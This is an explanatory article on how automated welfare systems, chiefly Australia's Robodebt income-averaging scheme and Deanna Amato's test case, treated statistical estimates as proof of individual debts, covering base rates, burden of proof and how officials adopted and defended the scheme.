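# When automated welfare systems treat statistical estimates as facts about individuals

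## What a benefit agency must establish, and what an estimate can tell it

Welfare agencies use computers to calculate payments, check claimants' reports against other public records, and flag claims that look wrong. Agencies in several countries have also treated a computer's estimate about a claimant, such as their income in a particular fortnight or whether they intended to defraud, as proven fact. The best-known cases are Australia's Robodebt scheme of the late 2010s, the MiDAS system that the US state of Michigan introduced in 2013, and the childcare benefits scandal in the Netherlands, over which the government resigned in 2021. In each case, an agency demanded money from thousands of people who did not owe it.

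### Benefits, periods and overpayments

A means-tested benefit goes only to people whose income or savings fall below a limit, and the payment usually shrinks as income rises. The agency works out the amount separately for each period, often a fortnight or a month. For example, a hypothetical benefit might pay 600 a fortnight, with claimants losing 50 for every 100 they earn above 150. Someone who earns 950 in one fortnight gets 200. If they earn nothing in a later fortnight, they still get the full 600 for it.

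An overpayment is benefit that an agency has paid to someone who was not entitled to it under the rules for that period. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most benefits in Britain, gives an example in its staff guide *Principles of Decision Making and Evidence*. Officials discover that a jobseeker spent a month abroad over a year ago. He loses his entitlement for that month but keeps the rest of his award.

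DWP pays benefits to about 24.3 million people. In *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), it estimates that it overpaid £9.9 billion in the latest financial year, or 3.2 per cent of what it spent. Fraud accounted for 2.2 percentage points of that, claimants' honest mistakes for 0.6 and officials' errors for 0.4, so by the department's own estimate nearly a third of the overpaid money involved no dishonesty. DWP overpaid 2 in every 100 State Pension claims, compared with 21 in every 100 claims for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. It bases these estimates on a sample of claims that a specialist team checks one by one.

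Checking every claim that way would cost far too much, so agencies use data matching, which compares records held by two bodies to find differences. Tax offices are an obvious source because employers report wages to them, so a job that a claimant forgot or concealed will often appear in the tax record. A difference between the two records, called a discrepancy, can have many causes. The claimant may have hidden some wages, but the employer may also have entered the wrong dates, the tax record may cover a whole year while the benefit record covers a fortnight, or the two records may belong to different people with similar names.

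### Whom to check, whether there was an overpayment, and whether anyone lied

When an agency finds a discrepancy, it can ask whether the claim deserves a check, whether it overpaid the claimant, and whether the claimant lied. Each question needs different evidence, and most problems arise when an agency treats the answer to one as the answer to another.

An estimate is well suited to choosing whom to check, because that is a decision about staff time. The agency may use a risk score, a number or rank computed from past cases for how likely a claim is to be wrong or fraudulent. It may also use a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for the fact that matters legally. Errors at this stage are tolerable as long as human review follows, meaning that a person looks at the case before anything happens to the claimant. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation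 study of food benefits in the United States, assumes that one flag in five is false and counts the time staff spend on false flags as a cost. Its results depend as much on the staff as on the software. If the AI spots all the errors it could detect, 21 jurisdictions reach the study's target by reviewing flagged cases alone, but only 17 do if it spots 60 per cent of them. The figures are the same when the software stays fixed and the reviewers' success in correcting real errors falls from 100 to 60 per cent.

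Whether the agency overpaid someone is a question about one person's past. Officials settle it by adjudication, which means applying legal rules to facts found about that person. DWP tells its decision makers to consider the evidence, establish the facts from it, and then apply the law to those facts. Establishing the facts produces a finding of fact, a formal conclusion that something happened, from which legal consequences follow. In a dispute about wages, the facts are the amounts earned in each period, and the evidence can include payslips, bank statements, the employer's answer and the claimant's own account. According to CPAG's *Investigating whether a benefit overpayment has taken place*, British officials may also consider interviews, social media accounts and surveillance.

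A computer match gives an agency a reason to start collecting this evidence. In *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 1-16* (2015), the U.S. Department of Labor told the states, which run unemployment benefits, to verify every match independently, hear the claimant before deciding that there was an overpayment, and keep paying until they had decided. In follow-up guidance, the department said that staff must contact the employer, or make reasonable attempts to, and check the weekly earnings even when the wage record had come from that employer.

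A wage record cannot show whether a person lied, because lying depends on what the person knew and intended. A false statement on a form may come from a misread question or a bad memory. The U.S. Department of Labor reasoned that deciding fraud requires judging credibility and intent, and concluded that agency staff, not an automated system, must do it. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions does not let its fraud investigators decide entitlement in cases they have investigated.

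People can also receive too much without any reason to suspect it. DWP reports overpayments of £660 million on Personal Independence Payment, a British disability benefit. That figure excludes another £1,030 million that went to people whom the department would not reasonably have expected to know that they should report a change. The department's fraud statistics include cases where fraudulent intent is only suspected, which may be adequate for a national estimate but would be a poor basis for a finding against a named person.

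### Proof, and what happens when nobody answers

The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be before a fact counts as established. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, but benefit decisions usually need much less. Social Security Scotland's *Balance of probabilities* (2017) describes the test this way: "if something is more likely than not, it's considered a fact". DWP allows its staff to ask for more evidence when what they have is too weak to support a finding either way.

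The burden of proof determines which side loses if a fact is not established. In Britain, a person claiming a benefit must first show that they meet its conditions. When the department wants money back, it must prove the amount.

*Kerr v Department for Social Development* (2004) shows how this works when nobody knows the answer. Thomas Kerr, a man in Northern Ireland with very little money, buried his brother in 1999 and claimed a state payment towards the cost. The rules barred him if another relative had been equally close to the dead man and was not on certain benefits. Kerr had not spoken to his surviving brother and sister for more than 20 years and could not say what they lived on. A tribunal put the burden of proof on him, so he lost. The House of Lords decided for him. The department could have looked up both siblings in its own records with their dates of birth, but it had never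 asked for them.

Lady Hale, who gave the main opinion, described a benefit claim as a co-operative investigation. The department knows which questions matter and must ask them, and the claimant must answer as well as he can. If a point is still unknown at the end, it should generally be decided against whichever side failed to do what it reasonably could. If both have done their best, the point is decided against the claimant when it concerns a basic condition of entitlement and against the department when it concerns an exception.

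The burden of proof can shift to the recipient in practice without any change in the law. An agency might send a former claimant an income figure taken from tax data, invite corrections, and raise a debt if none arrive within four weeks. The agency is still legally required to prove the sum, but its figure stands unless the recipient produces evidence against it, and the recipient may have moved house, fallen ill or thrown away the payslips. The agency is then treating a missing reply or a missing payslip as an admission that the figure is correct.

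The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the official inquiry into the Australian scheme, found a change of this kind. Its report, in a passage republished by Self-Employed Australia, explains that compliance officers used to examine the file, deal with the recipient and use legal powers to get information from employers. Under Robodebt, recipients received a gross income figure for a period that might not match the time they had worked, and had to supply details to contradict it or face a debt. Community Legal Centres Australia, in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, points out that this often meant finding bank statements and payslips from several years earlier, even though the department had the legal power to demand them itself.

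It is sometimes fair to draw a conclusion from missing evidence. DWP gives the example of a man who declares savings of £20,000, is refused benefit, and returns four weeks later to say that he has spent it all but can't prove any of the spending. The official decides that he still has the money. This inference is fair because the man supplied the starting figure himself, the events were recent, and he would have had any receipts. Without those conditions, the inference quickly becomes weak.

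Legislators can also state openly what happens when a claimant doesn't reply. They can do this with a deeming rule, a law that requires something to be treated as true whether or not it is. Under one such rule, British claimants who, without good cause, fail to return a health questionnaire are treated as capable of work. Under the narrower American guidance, if someone ignores a well-founded request to report to the agency, the state may apply its penalty for not reporting until the person complies, but the failure to report doesn't establish what the person earned last year.

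### How often a flag is right

In an invented example, an agency has overpaid 2 per cent of its 100,000 claimants, or 2,000 people. It buys software that flags 90 per cent of those 2,000 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other claimants.

The software flags 1,800 of the 2,000 overpaid claimants and 4,900 of the other 98,000. The agency therefore overpaid only 1,800 of the 6,700 people flagged, or about 27 per cent. The supplier could still truthfully advertise the software as 95 per cent accurate, because it sorts 94,900 of the 100,000 claimants correctly.

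The flags are a good way to choose whom to check. A reviewer who picked files at random would find an overpayment in one file out of 50, compared with more than one in four flagged files. But a flag alone doesn't meet even the "more likely than not" standard of proof. Suppose the agency demands money from all 6,700 people flagged and treats silence as confirmation of the debt. If half of those who owe money and half of those who don't never reply, the agency ends up with 3,350 uncontested debts, 2,450 of them against people who owe nothing.

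Much of this result comes from the base rate, the share of the whole population for whom the thing is true. An overpaid person in the example is 18 times as likely as anyone else to be flagged (90 per cent against 5 per cent), but a flag is more likely right than wrong only if the agency has overpaid more than one claimant in 19, or about 5.3 per cent. If the agency had overpaid 21 in 100, as DWP has with Universal Credit, about 83 per cent of the same software's flags would be right. For every 100,000 claimants, it would still flag 3,950 who had received the correct amount.

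*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) describes the same fall for COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. In a group where 17.3 per cent of people went on to commit a violent offence, 47 per cent of those with high scores for violence did so. If the score had the same predictive power in a group with a base rate of 2 per cent, the projected figure would be 8 per cent. Lawyers can easily miss this effect. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) criticises the EU's Court of Justice for failing to address it when the court ruled on the screening of air passengers' data.

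The error rates of a real system are often unknown, at least while it is running. Other things are easier to find out, and they largely determine what happens to claimants:

- what the system estimated, and from which records;
- what the law required the agency to establish;
- who had to produce evidence, and whether they could get hold of it;
- what happened to people who did not answer;
- whether a person decided the case, or a computer issued the decision without anyone considering it, which is automatic adjudication.

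## Deanna Amato's debt: a year's pay spread evenly over each fortnight

In 2019, Deanna Amato sued the Commonwealth, Australia's national government, over a Robodebt. The two sides set out the events, down to the minutes when officials phoned her, in the Australian Government Solicitor's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), which lets readers follow her debt from the first letter to the court order.

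In the Australian financial year from July 2011 to June 2012, Amato worked for a café company. She began a full-time university course in February 2012 and went from full-time to casual work, according to *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case*, by two of her lawyers, Browne and Brumby-Rendell (2020). She then claimed Austudy, a benefit for full-time students aged 25 or older. Each fortnight's payment shrinks as the student's income in that fortnight rises. Centrelink, the government's benefits service, paid her $2,882.20 for the six fortnights from 4 April to 26 June 2012, based on the income she reported for those fortnights.

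Amato's last benefit payment came in July 2014, and she moved out of her house in Northcote that October. She didn't have to give Centrelink her new address because she was no longer claiming anything.

### From an annual total to a fortnightly income

In August 2017 the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, received tax office data showing that Amato's employer had paid her $24,811 over the whole 2011–12 financial year. To look for a discrepancy, the department multiplied a person's pay for the year by the share of the year they had spent on benefit, so three months on benefit gave a quarter of the year's pay. It then compared the result with the income the person had reported. In Amato's case the two figures differed.

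The department sent her a registered letter on 19 September, warning that it might apply the tax office's figures to her record. Australia Post confirmed delivery to the Northcote house. A second registered letter in October came back marked "return to sender". The department sent a third letter to the same address by ordinary post.

At 8.21 in the morning on 27 February 2018, a compliance officer ran a provisional calculation, which produced a debt. Three minutes later an officer rang Amato's phone, got no answer and left a message asking her to call back. The same thing happened at 10.49 the next day. At 11.42 an officer decided that she owed money. The calculation went like this:

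1. Divide $24,811 by the 366 days of the financial year (2012 was a leap year), which gives $67.79 a day.
2. Multiply the daily amount by 14, which gives $949.05 a fortnight.
3. Replace the income Amato had reported for each fortnight with $949.05.
4. Work out how much Austudy a person with that income would get, and subtract it from what Centrelink had paid her for the fortnight.
5. Add up the differences.

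The total was $2,924.28. The officer added a penalty of $291.10, and on 2 March the department posted a demand for $3,215.38 to Northcote.

This method, income averaging, gives the right answer only if the person earned the same amount every fortnight. According to Browne and Brumby-Rendell, it overstated Amato's income almost fourfold for the fortnights she was on Austudy, so her real pay then was probably near $250 a fortnight. On that figure, she earned about $23,300 in the rest of the year, or almost $1,160 a fortnight. The average of $949.05 was far too high for the months she was claiming and too low for the months she worked full time.

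The officer's calculation also wrongly covered seven fortnights, starting on 21 March, when Centrelink had paid Amato for only six. The department asked her to repay $2,924.28, before the penalty, for a period in which it had paid her $2,882.20.

### What the officers had to do

A compliance officer made the decision, so this was not automatic adjudication, but the officer had very little to decide. The department's manual, the Operational Blueprint, set out what to do when someone had not replied within 28 days of the first letter. Officers first averaged the tax data. If that produced a debt of more than $50, they searched the department's own records for an explanation, such as an earlier debt for the same job or wages already checked against payslips.

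If the records did not fully explain the difference, the officer had to choose which income figures to use. The officer could use averaged tax data, but could use the income the person had reported at the time only if a phone conversation verified it. An officer who could not reach the person, or who got no satisfactory explanation, was to treat the calculation as accurate enough to support a debt.

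Amato's file therefore held two sets of figures for the autumn of 2012. Her own reports covered the right fortnights, but the officer could not use them without speaking to her, whereas the tax figure covered a whole year and required no conversation with anyone. In a note after the second call, quoted in Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019), the officer explained the decision: "Because customer failed to answer both attempts, match data will be applied". The missed calls added no evidence for the average.

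The officer's check could not have caught the error because it relied on the same assumption as the first comparison, that Amato earned at the same rate all year. It would have produced the same debt whatever her payslips showed.

Amato's silence was also poor evidence. Unlike the man in DWP's savings example, she had supplied neither the annual total nor the average. The pay was more than five years old, and she didn't know that anyone had asked about it.

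Under the manual, officers also added a "recovery fee" when a person had not provided information about their income. Amato paid this fee for not answering letters that she had never received.

### The tax refund

Most of the next stage was automated. The department looked for people who had stopped receiving benefits, had an overdue debt of at least $20 and had no repayment plan. When one of them was due a tax refund, the department's system sent the tax office the amount of the debt, and the tax office paid the department the refund up to that amount. Lawyers call this a garnishee, where a creditor takes money that a third party owes the debtor.

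On 3 September 2018 the Commonwealth took Amato's whole refund for the year, $1,709.87. Ten days later she updated her address through the government's online portal. The earlier letters were not available there, and the department did not resend them or try to contact her at the new address. She found out around 25 January 2019, when her accountant told her the refund was gone. By then the department had sent eight letters to Northcote and phoned her three times.

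She called the department in February. An officer found the extra fortnight and removed it, which reduced the alleged overpayment to $2,504.42 and the penalty to $250.40, but the officer still used the averaged income. In April Amato agreed to a repayment plan and paid $60 under it. On 6 June she went to court.

### What the pay records showed

Amato's court case had been running for about a month when the department used its legal power to demand information from her former employer and her bank. The employer answered within a week and the bank within two. On 21 August an official used their records to recalculate her Austudy entitlement for each fortnight.

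Centrelink had overpaid her by $1.48 in the first of her six fortnights and underpaid her by $3.81 in the second. The other four payments were correct. The official also found that she should have received $482.83 for the fortnight before those six, from 21 March to 3 April, but had been paid nothing. Overall, Centrelink had underpaid her by $485.16.

The department's letter to Amato mentioned only the $1.48, which it waived. Browne and Brumby-Rendell say a freedom of information request revealed the underpayment. The Commonwealth refunded the $1,769.87 it had collected, but her lawyers did not sue for the missing Austudy. The Canberra Times column *Robodebt defeat is great news for the quiet Australians* said a time limit would stop her ever getting it. Amato told The New Daily, in *Centrelink clears robo-debt in legal case* (2019), that officials had been "capable of finding out if my reporting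 was correct" all along.

Victoria Legal Aid, the public legal service that represented Amato, was looking for a test case, and hers was especially clear. The size of the error therefore doesn't indicate how wrong other Robodebts were, but it does show what the department could learn in two weeks by asking.

### The argument over what the department had to prove

Her lawyers first argued that the department had to establish what Amato had earned in particular fortnights, and that it had only a total for the year. Under Australia's Social Security Act, a benefit payment becomes a debt "if, and only if" a provision of the Act makes it one. The relevant provision covers payments to which the person was not entitled, and entitlement to Austudy depended on income in each fortnight.

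The tax data recorded the wages that the employer paid during the year, while Austudy claimants reported the wages they had earned in a fortnight, whenever the money arrived. Pay for late June that reached Amato in July would have appeared in the next year's tax data.

The lawyers argued that pay for the wrong period couldn't be evidence of pay in the right one. This is a little too strong as a general rule. If someone was on benefit all year and the tax office recorded far more income than they had reported, that would suggest some of the reports were wrong, though not which fortnights were affected or how much the person owed. But Amato was paid Austudy for less than a quarter of the year, so her total did not even suggest that. The lawyers also argued, more modestly, that a student who gets Austudy for part of a year probably earns different amounts before and after she starts studying,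 which is hard to answer.

Second, they argued that the department had to determine that a debt existed before demanding the money. The Act did not say this explicitly, so they relied on older cases. In *Director-General of Social Services v Hangan* (1982), the judges had held that officials needed to decide that the conditions for a debt were met before recovering it. That case concerned an earlier version of the law, and the lawyers acknowledged that no court had examined the current provisions in detail.

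A letter demanding payment did not prove that the debt existed. In Australian tax law, a notice of assessment is conclusive evidence of the amount due unless the taxpayer formally challenges it and proves a different figure, but the benefits legislation had no such rule. It also had no rule that treated a year's wages as if they had been earned evenly across its fortnights. Parliament had allowed some other kinds of income, including certain leave and termination payments, to be spread over longer periods, but it had specifically excluded earnings from work from the rule that spread some lump sums over 52 weeks.

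Finally, the lawyers pointed out that the department could have obtained the real figures. It had the power to demand them from employers and banks, and did so once Amato sued. Its power to demand a statement from a former claimant covered only matters that had arisen in the previous 13 weeks. The department was getting round that limit by threatening people with a debt unless they explained their earnings from years before.

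The Commonwealth answered that officers could infer from Amato's silence that she "did not dispute" the tax office's figures, and could then conclude that she owed the money. Her lawyers replied that this reversed the burden of proof. The officers knew only that she had not contacted them, and the returned letter gave them good reason to think she had not heard from them.

The law professor Terry Carney (2020), in *Run-away Robodebt Train Derailed*, also argued that Centrelink carries the "practical onus" of establishing a debt, citing *McDonald*, a 1984 Federal Court case. He added that *Briginshaw*, a 1938 case in which Australia's High Court called for stronger evidence when an allegation is serious, made that burden heavier.

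*Briginshaw* mattered most for the penalty. The Act allowed a penalty if a debt arose because a person had failed to provide legally required income information or had "knowingly or recklessly" given false information. The department's letters were not formal legal notices, so Amato had no legal duty to answer them. In court the Commonwealth instead relied on the second ground. It argued that, on the information the officers had, she had misreported her income knowingly or recklessly, and its only basis for this was the average.

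Seizing the refund raised a separate problem because the Commonwealth could do so only if it had first tried to arrange repayment by instalments and could establish that the person had failed to agree to a reasonable plan. Her lawyers argued that she could not have failed to agree to a plan for a debt she did not know about.

### A concession instead of a judgment

Amato's case was Victoria Legal Aid's second attempt to get a court to rule on averaging. Its first client, Madeleine Masterton, had gone to court in February 2019 over a debt of $3,725.04. Within a week, Centrelink cut the debt to $602.87. It then recalculated without averaging and found she owed nothing, and the Commonwealth argued the court had nothing left to decide. According to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022), a government solicitor had advised in March that Masterton's chance of winning was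 "very good".

The Commonwealth also wiped Amato's debt and gave back her money. But it had kept her tax refund for almost a year, and she was claiming interest on it, which came to $92.06. Her lawyers argued that the court could not decide whether she was entitled to the interest without first deciding whether the debt was lawful.

They filed their submissions on 11 November 2019. Eight days later the department told its staff to stop raising debts on averaged tax data alone. On 25 November, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), the Commonwealth conceded in a letter to the court that the averaging, the penalty and the seizure of the refund had been unlawful in Amato's case. Justice Jennifer Davies made the orders on 27 November, about a week before the hearing was due.

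These were consent orders, agreed to by both sides. The court declared the demand invalid because the information in front of the officer could not have satisfied anyone that Amato owed the money. According to a note attached to the orders, the calculation assumed that she had earned her annual income in equal fortnightly amounts. The officer had "no probative material" for that assumption, meaning no evidence that would help to prove it, and had Amato's own reports as evidence against it. The Canberra Times quoted the note's conclusion that the decision was "irrational, in the requisite legal sense", which in this kind of case means that the evidence gave no logical support for it. The penalty and the garnishee were invalid too, and the Commonwealth had to pay the interest and Amato's legal costs.

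The two sides wrote these reasons themselves and sent them to the court in a joint letter, but newspapers reported them as the court's finding. The judge did not hear argument about whether silence could support a debt, or whether the reasoning in *Hangan* still applied. The orders settled the matter between Amato and the Commonwealth, but they were not a reasoned judgment that other courts would have to follow. The Commonwealth had nevertheless accepted that an officer with only an annual total and a set of contradictory fortnightly reports could not rationally find a debt. That concession mattered a lot because the department had used the same method on many other people.

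People soon disagreed about how far the orders went. Carney (2019), in *Robodebt failed its day in court, what now?*, read them as confirming that averages are no evidence at all and that Centrelink can't make people disprove a debt. The minister responsible, Stuart Robert, spoke of needing "additional proof points" and said that the burden of proof had not changed. The reasons in the note are narrower than Carney's reading, since they concern what one officer had on file about one person, but they don't support the minister's suggestion that the change was a small refinement.

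In 2021 the court made similar declarations for a class of recipients, again with the Commonwealth's consent, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*. The declarations apply where the department relied solely on averaged tax data and had no other evidence, such as evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant amount each fortnight.

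## Robodebt: how the averaging scheme was adopted, defended and ended

The Department of Human Services raised Amato's debt under a scheme that ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The government adopted it in the May 2015 budget as Employment Income Matching, and critics later named it Robodebt. Ministers expected the scheme to provide most of the savings in a $1.7 billion, five-year package.

### From 20,000 files a year to 866,857 discrepancies

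The department had compared its records with the tax office's for years before 2015. The Royal Commission's overview of the scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes the old procedure. Staff picked out about 20,000 files a year, those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer then investigated each one, if necessary by asking the employer for exact pay details, before the department raised any debt. Officers averaged a person's income only in limited circumstances, often because the recipient agreed that the average matched their actual earnings.

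The new measure covered 866,857 discrepancies from three tax years, 2010–11 to 2012–13, about 14 times as many per year as staff had been reviewing. The department planned to move most of the work to the recipients. It sent each person the income figure from the tax office and told them to go online and confirm or correct it. If the person didn't reply, agreed with the figure, or gave an answer that didn't explain the discrepancy, the system spread the pay evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole tax year, and calculated a debt. Officials expected most cases to be adjudicated automatically, with little or no staff involvement.

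Recipients therefore had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's own website, at least when the scheme began, told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some recipients didn't want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. The staff who designed the letters deliberately left out the compliance division's phone number so that people would have to reply online.

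The Royal Commission thought the plan overestimated how much money there was to find. Staff had already reviewed about 20,000 files for each year, and those files had probably yielded most of the money. The department's own ranking had put the remaining files lower down. The department was therefore about to demand less evidence in a group where overpayments were probably rarer or smaller.

After pilots in 2015 and a limited release to about 1,000 people, the department fully launched the online system in September 2016. The department was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files it had once examined in a year.

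### How averaging got through Cabinet

The Department of Human Services ran Centrelink and paid benefits, while the Department of Social Services handled benefits policy and legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), which investigated six people referred by the Royal Commission, reconstructs the scheme's origins from emails by staff at the two departments.

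Human Services came up with the idea in 2014. In November an official there said the department had received 260,000 tax matches for the latest year but had enough staff to check only about 30,000. Under the proposal, it would calculate debts for the rest automatically, without checking with employers. She said this required a policy change allowing officials to treat earnings as annual income. Mark Withnell, the manager responsible for payment integrity, said the proposal would probably save nearly $1 billion over four years.

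David Mason, an acting director in Social Services' means-testing branch, had already advised on 7 November 2014 that averaging "does not accord with legislation, which specifies that employment income is assessed fortnightly". He couldn't see how officials would defend such decisions in a tribunal or court, particularly when Human Services had the legal power to ask employers. He warned that some debts would be too high and that recipients might be put off appealing. Five days later, a colleague wrote that Social Services would take the idea "off the table" and tell Human Services once the legal advice arrived.

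The legal advice of 18 December was one cautious sentence: a debt derived from averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Social Services didn't pass on its conclusions before Christmas.

Staff at Human Services read the law differently. One of them had concluded in October that the Social Security Act allowed averaging and that only current policy prevented it. In December the department drafted a formal proposal and ticked "no" beside the question of whether it needed legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that anyone had consulted the department's lawyers about the draft.

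Officials had also tried the method on old records. Averaging the income produced a debt in 94 per cent of cases for the 2010–11 tax year, and it increased the debts by 13.06 per cent across the three years. Neither figure measured what people owed. If the records already disagreed with the tax data, recalculating benefits from the tax data would nearly always produce a debt. The total can also rise only modestly when the errors for individuals are large, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out.

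Scott Morrison, later Australia's prime minister, became Minister for Social Services on 23 December 2014 and asked for ways to protect the integrity of welfare spending. In a January interview, he said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". On 12 February, Human Services sent him a paper that included averaging and reported Social Services' advice that the law would have to change. He signed it on 20 February, agreeing that officials should develop the measure and the necessary changes to policy and legislation.

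The proposal that officials had drafted for Cabinet by 3 March left out the warning. It didn't mention averaging or any legal risk, and it stated that no legislation was required. It also contained the sentence "The new approach will not change how income is assessed or overpayments calculated." Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved it on 25 March, less than five weeks after Morrison had signed the earlier paper.

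Some officials later maintained that the plan had changed in between, so that Social Services no longer had anything to object to. The Royal Commission didn't find this claim credible from anyone closely involved. The proposal still provided for 866,857 reviews, and the expected gross savings had fallen only from $1.2 billion to $1.1 billion. The department couldn't have reached those numbers by going back to its old procedure. The Royal Commission also pointed out that honest legislation would have required Parliament to change the rules under which people had received benefits years earlier, and that the opposition would have been considerable.

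Morrison, the minister, knew that the plan relied on averaging and had read that it needed a change in the law. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, quotes the Royal Commission's finding that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he "chose not to inquire" into why the advice had reversed.

### How often averaging was wrong

In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of the people the department wrote to got in touch, which was a clear warning. The Royal Commission calculated, in a passage included in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, that if the same thing happened on a large scale, 60 per cent of the planned interventions, or about 520,000 cases, would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. That percentage matches the share of people who didn't respond in the pilots. It is a forecast of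 how many debts would rest on averages, not an error rate measured by checking debts against payslips.

In practice the proportion was higher. By 27 January 2017, according to the department's figures, 99,404 people had averaged debts, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. Even people who replied to the letter could have their income averaged. Some logged on, saw the correct employer and the correct total for the year, and confirmed them. The department hadn't warned them that it would then spread the total over the whole period, even if they had worked for only part of it.

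Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, measured how often people's pay was as steady as averaging assumed. When he wrote about averaging in 2017, he thought Centrelink couldn't possibly be doing it. His later report for the Royal Commission used Department of Social Services data on five kinds of payment between 2010–11 and 2018–19. About 91 per cent of the people Robodebt reviewed between 2016 and 2019 had received one of them. He summarised the report in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

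Among recipients who had any income, fewer than 3 per cent of those on youth payments had a stable income across the tax year, as did around 5 per cent of those on Austudy and on Newstart, the main unemployment benefit, and between 5 and 10 per cent of those on parenting payments. Of those with variable income, more than 90 per cent had periods when it differed from their own average by more than $100 a fortnight, and more than 80 per cent had periods when it differed by more than $200. In the hypothetical benefit described at the start, which falls by 50 for every extra 100 earned, an error of 200 in a fortnight's income changes that fortnight's payment by 100.

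Many people also moved on and off benefits, as Amato did. About 783,000 people were on Newstart at the start of the 2015–16 tax year, and during the year 500,000 joined and 325,000 left. For anyone who claimed between jobs, the annual total included wages from months when they weren't on benefits.

Whiteford's report gives his own views and is not a finding of the inquiry, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Publications* page. But his data came from the department responsible for benefits policy, and he was testing a simple claim. His figures cover recipients in general, while Robodebt dealt only with those who had a discrepancy. The figures therefore probably make the scheme look better than it was, since someone with steady pay who reported it correctly would have had no discrepancy.

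Someone whose pay varied from fortnight to fortnight could still have reported too little income and owed a debt, and averaging could set that debt too low. When recipients sued in 2019, the Commonwealth maintained that several of the lead applicants had been overpaid. It later refunded the averaged debts whether or not the recipient had been overpaid, so the refunds don't show how many people had been paid correctly. The evidence does show that the calculation's assumption of steady pay was false for at least nine in ten recipients with earnings.

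The system made other mistakes too. A Centrelink worker who went to a journalist in January 2017 said it counted wages twice when it failed to recognise that two versions of a name belonged to the same employer, and that it included income that should have been exempt. She also said staff were not allowed to check its results against evidence that people or their employers had already provided.

 The department publicly dismissed her claims as incorrect, but it also brought in a manual check.

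### The official defences

By December 2016, newspapers were reporting many cases of people with plainly wrong debts, some of whom had first heard about them from a debt collector. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the Minister for Human Services, Alan Tudge, explaining how averaging produced the errors. The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at this point, but ministers defended it. The Commission also found that Tudge had abused his power by using information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

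In 2018, officials put their two main arguments for averaging to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. They said that averaged tax data was the best available evidence, and that the department used it only when a person had not taken the opportunity to provide something better.

The department usually had better evidence available than averaged income. As in Amato's case, it held the person's own fortnightly reports and could have demanded pay records from the employer. Even the best evidence on file may be too weak to prove a debt.

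The department couldn't investigate hundreds of thousands of discrepancies by hand. That would have been a good reason to leave the smaller ones alone, or to ask Parliament for a deeming rule that treated annual pay as if people had earned it evenly, but it wasn't evidence of what a particular person earned in a particular fortnight. In 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior barrister, advised that averaged data couldn't support a debt without further evidence that the person had a consistent fortnightly income over periods matching those the employer had declared.

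The opportunity to respond was also more limited than it sounded. The department wrote to the addresses it had on file, as it did with Amato, although the pilots had shown that most people wouldn't contact it. The debt notices contained no explanation of the calculation that people were supposed to dispute.

Ministers also maintained that the system hadn't changed. Data matching was old, and averaging had been used before in a few cases, but the scheme was new in raising debts from tax figures that neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed.

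### Why the tribunal and the Ombudsman didn't stop it

Recipients could challenge a debt in the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. Justice Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia noted in 2021 that tribunal members had rejected averaging as a basis for a debt in about 29 decisions by 30 May 2017. The scheme continued for another two and a half years.

These decisions settled only the individual cases. Human Services followed the tribunal's orders for each person who had appealed, usually by getting other evidence, and kept averaging for everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this first level, so other recipients and their lawyers couldn't easily find out about them. If the department thought the members were wrong, it could have appealed to the tribunal's higher level, where a ruling would have been harder to ignore, but it didn't. The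 law required the head of Social Services to apply policy with due regard to relevant tribunal decisions. Human Services should have referred these rulings to Social Services but mostly didn't.

Few people reached the tribunal, because they first had to work out what the department had done, and its documents made that almost impossible.

The Ombudsman began an investigation in January 2017. Social Services obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who wrote that officials could rely on averaged income "as a last resort" if a person failed to provide information. The opinion cited no legislation or case law for this. The department gave the opinion to the Ombudsman, but handed over the 2014 advice only when pressed.

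Its officials then had to explain why the two conflicted. They told the Ombudsman that Human Services had since started letting people correct the tax data, which had removed the concern. This was untrue, because the draft proposal of December 2014 already let people update the information before the department applied it. The explanation made little sense in any case, since a chance to reply doesn't change how the Act measures income. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

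In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported many technical faults but was satisfied that the system raised accurate debts on the available information, and that its rules reflected the law. He didn't ask publicly whether the legislation permitted averaging. For the next two years, ministers and officials defended the scheme by citing his report to journalists, a Senate committee and academic critics as proof that it was lawful. The Ombudsman raised the legal question again in 2018, but Human Services persuaded him to leave it out of his 2019 follow-up report.

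The government also received a clear warning from outside. In 2018 a tribunal member ruled averaging unlawful, relying partly on an article by Carney, a former member. Social Services asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice, and in August the firm sent a draft concluding that averaging tax data in this way was not permissible. Nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it.

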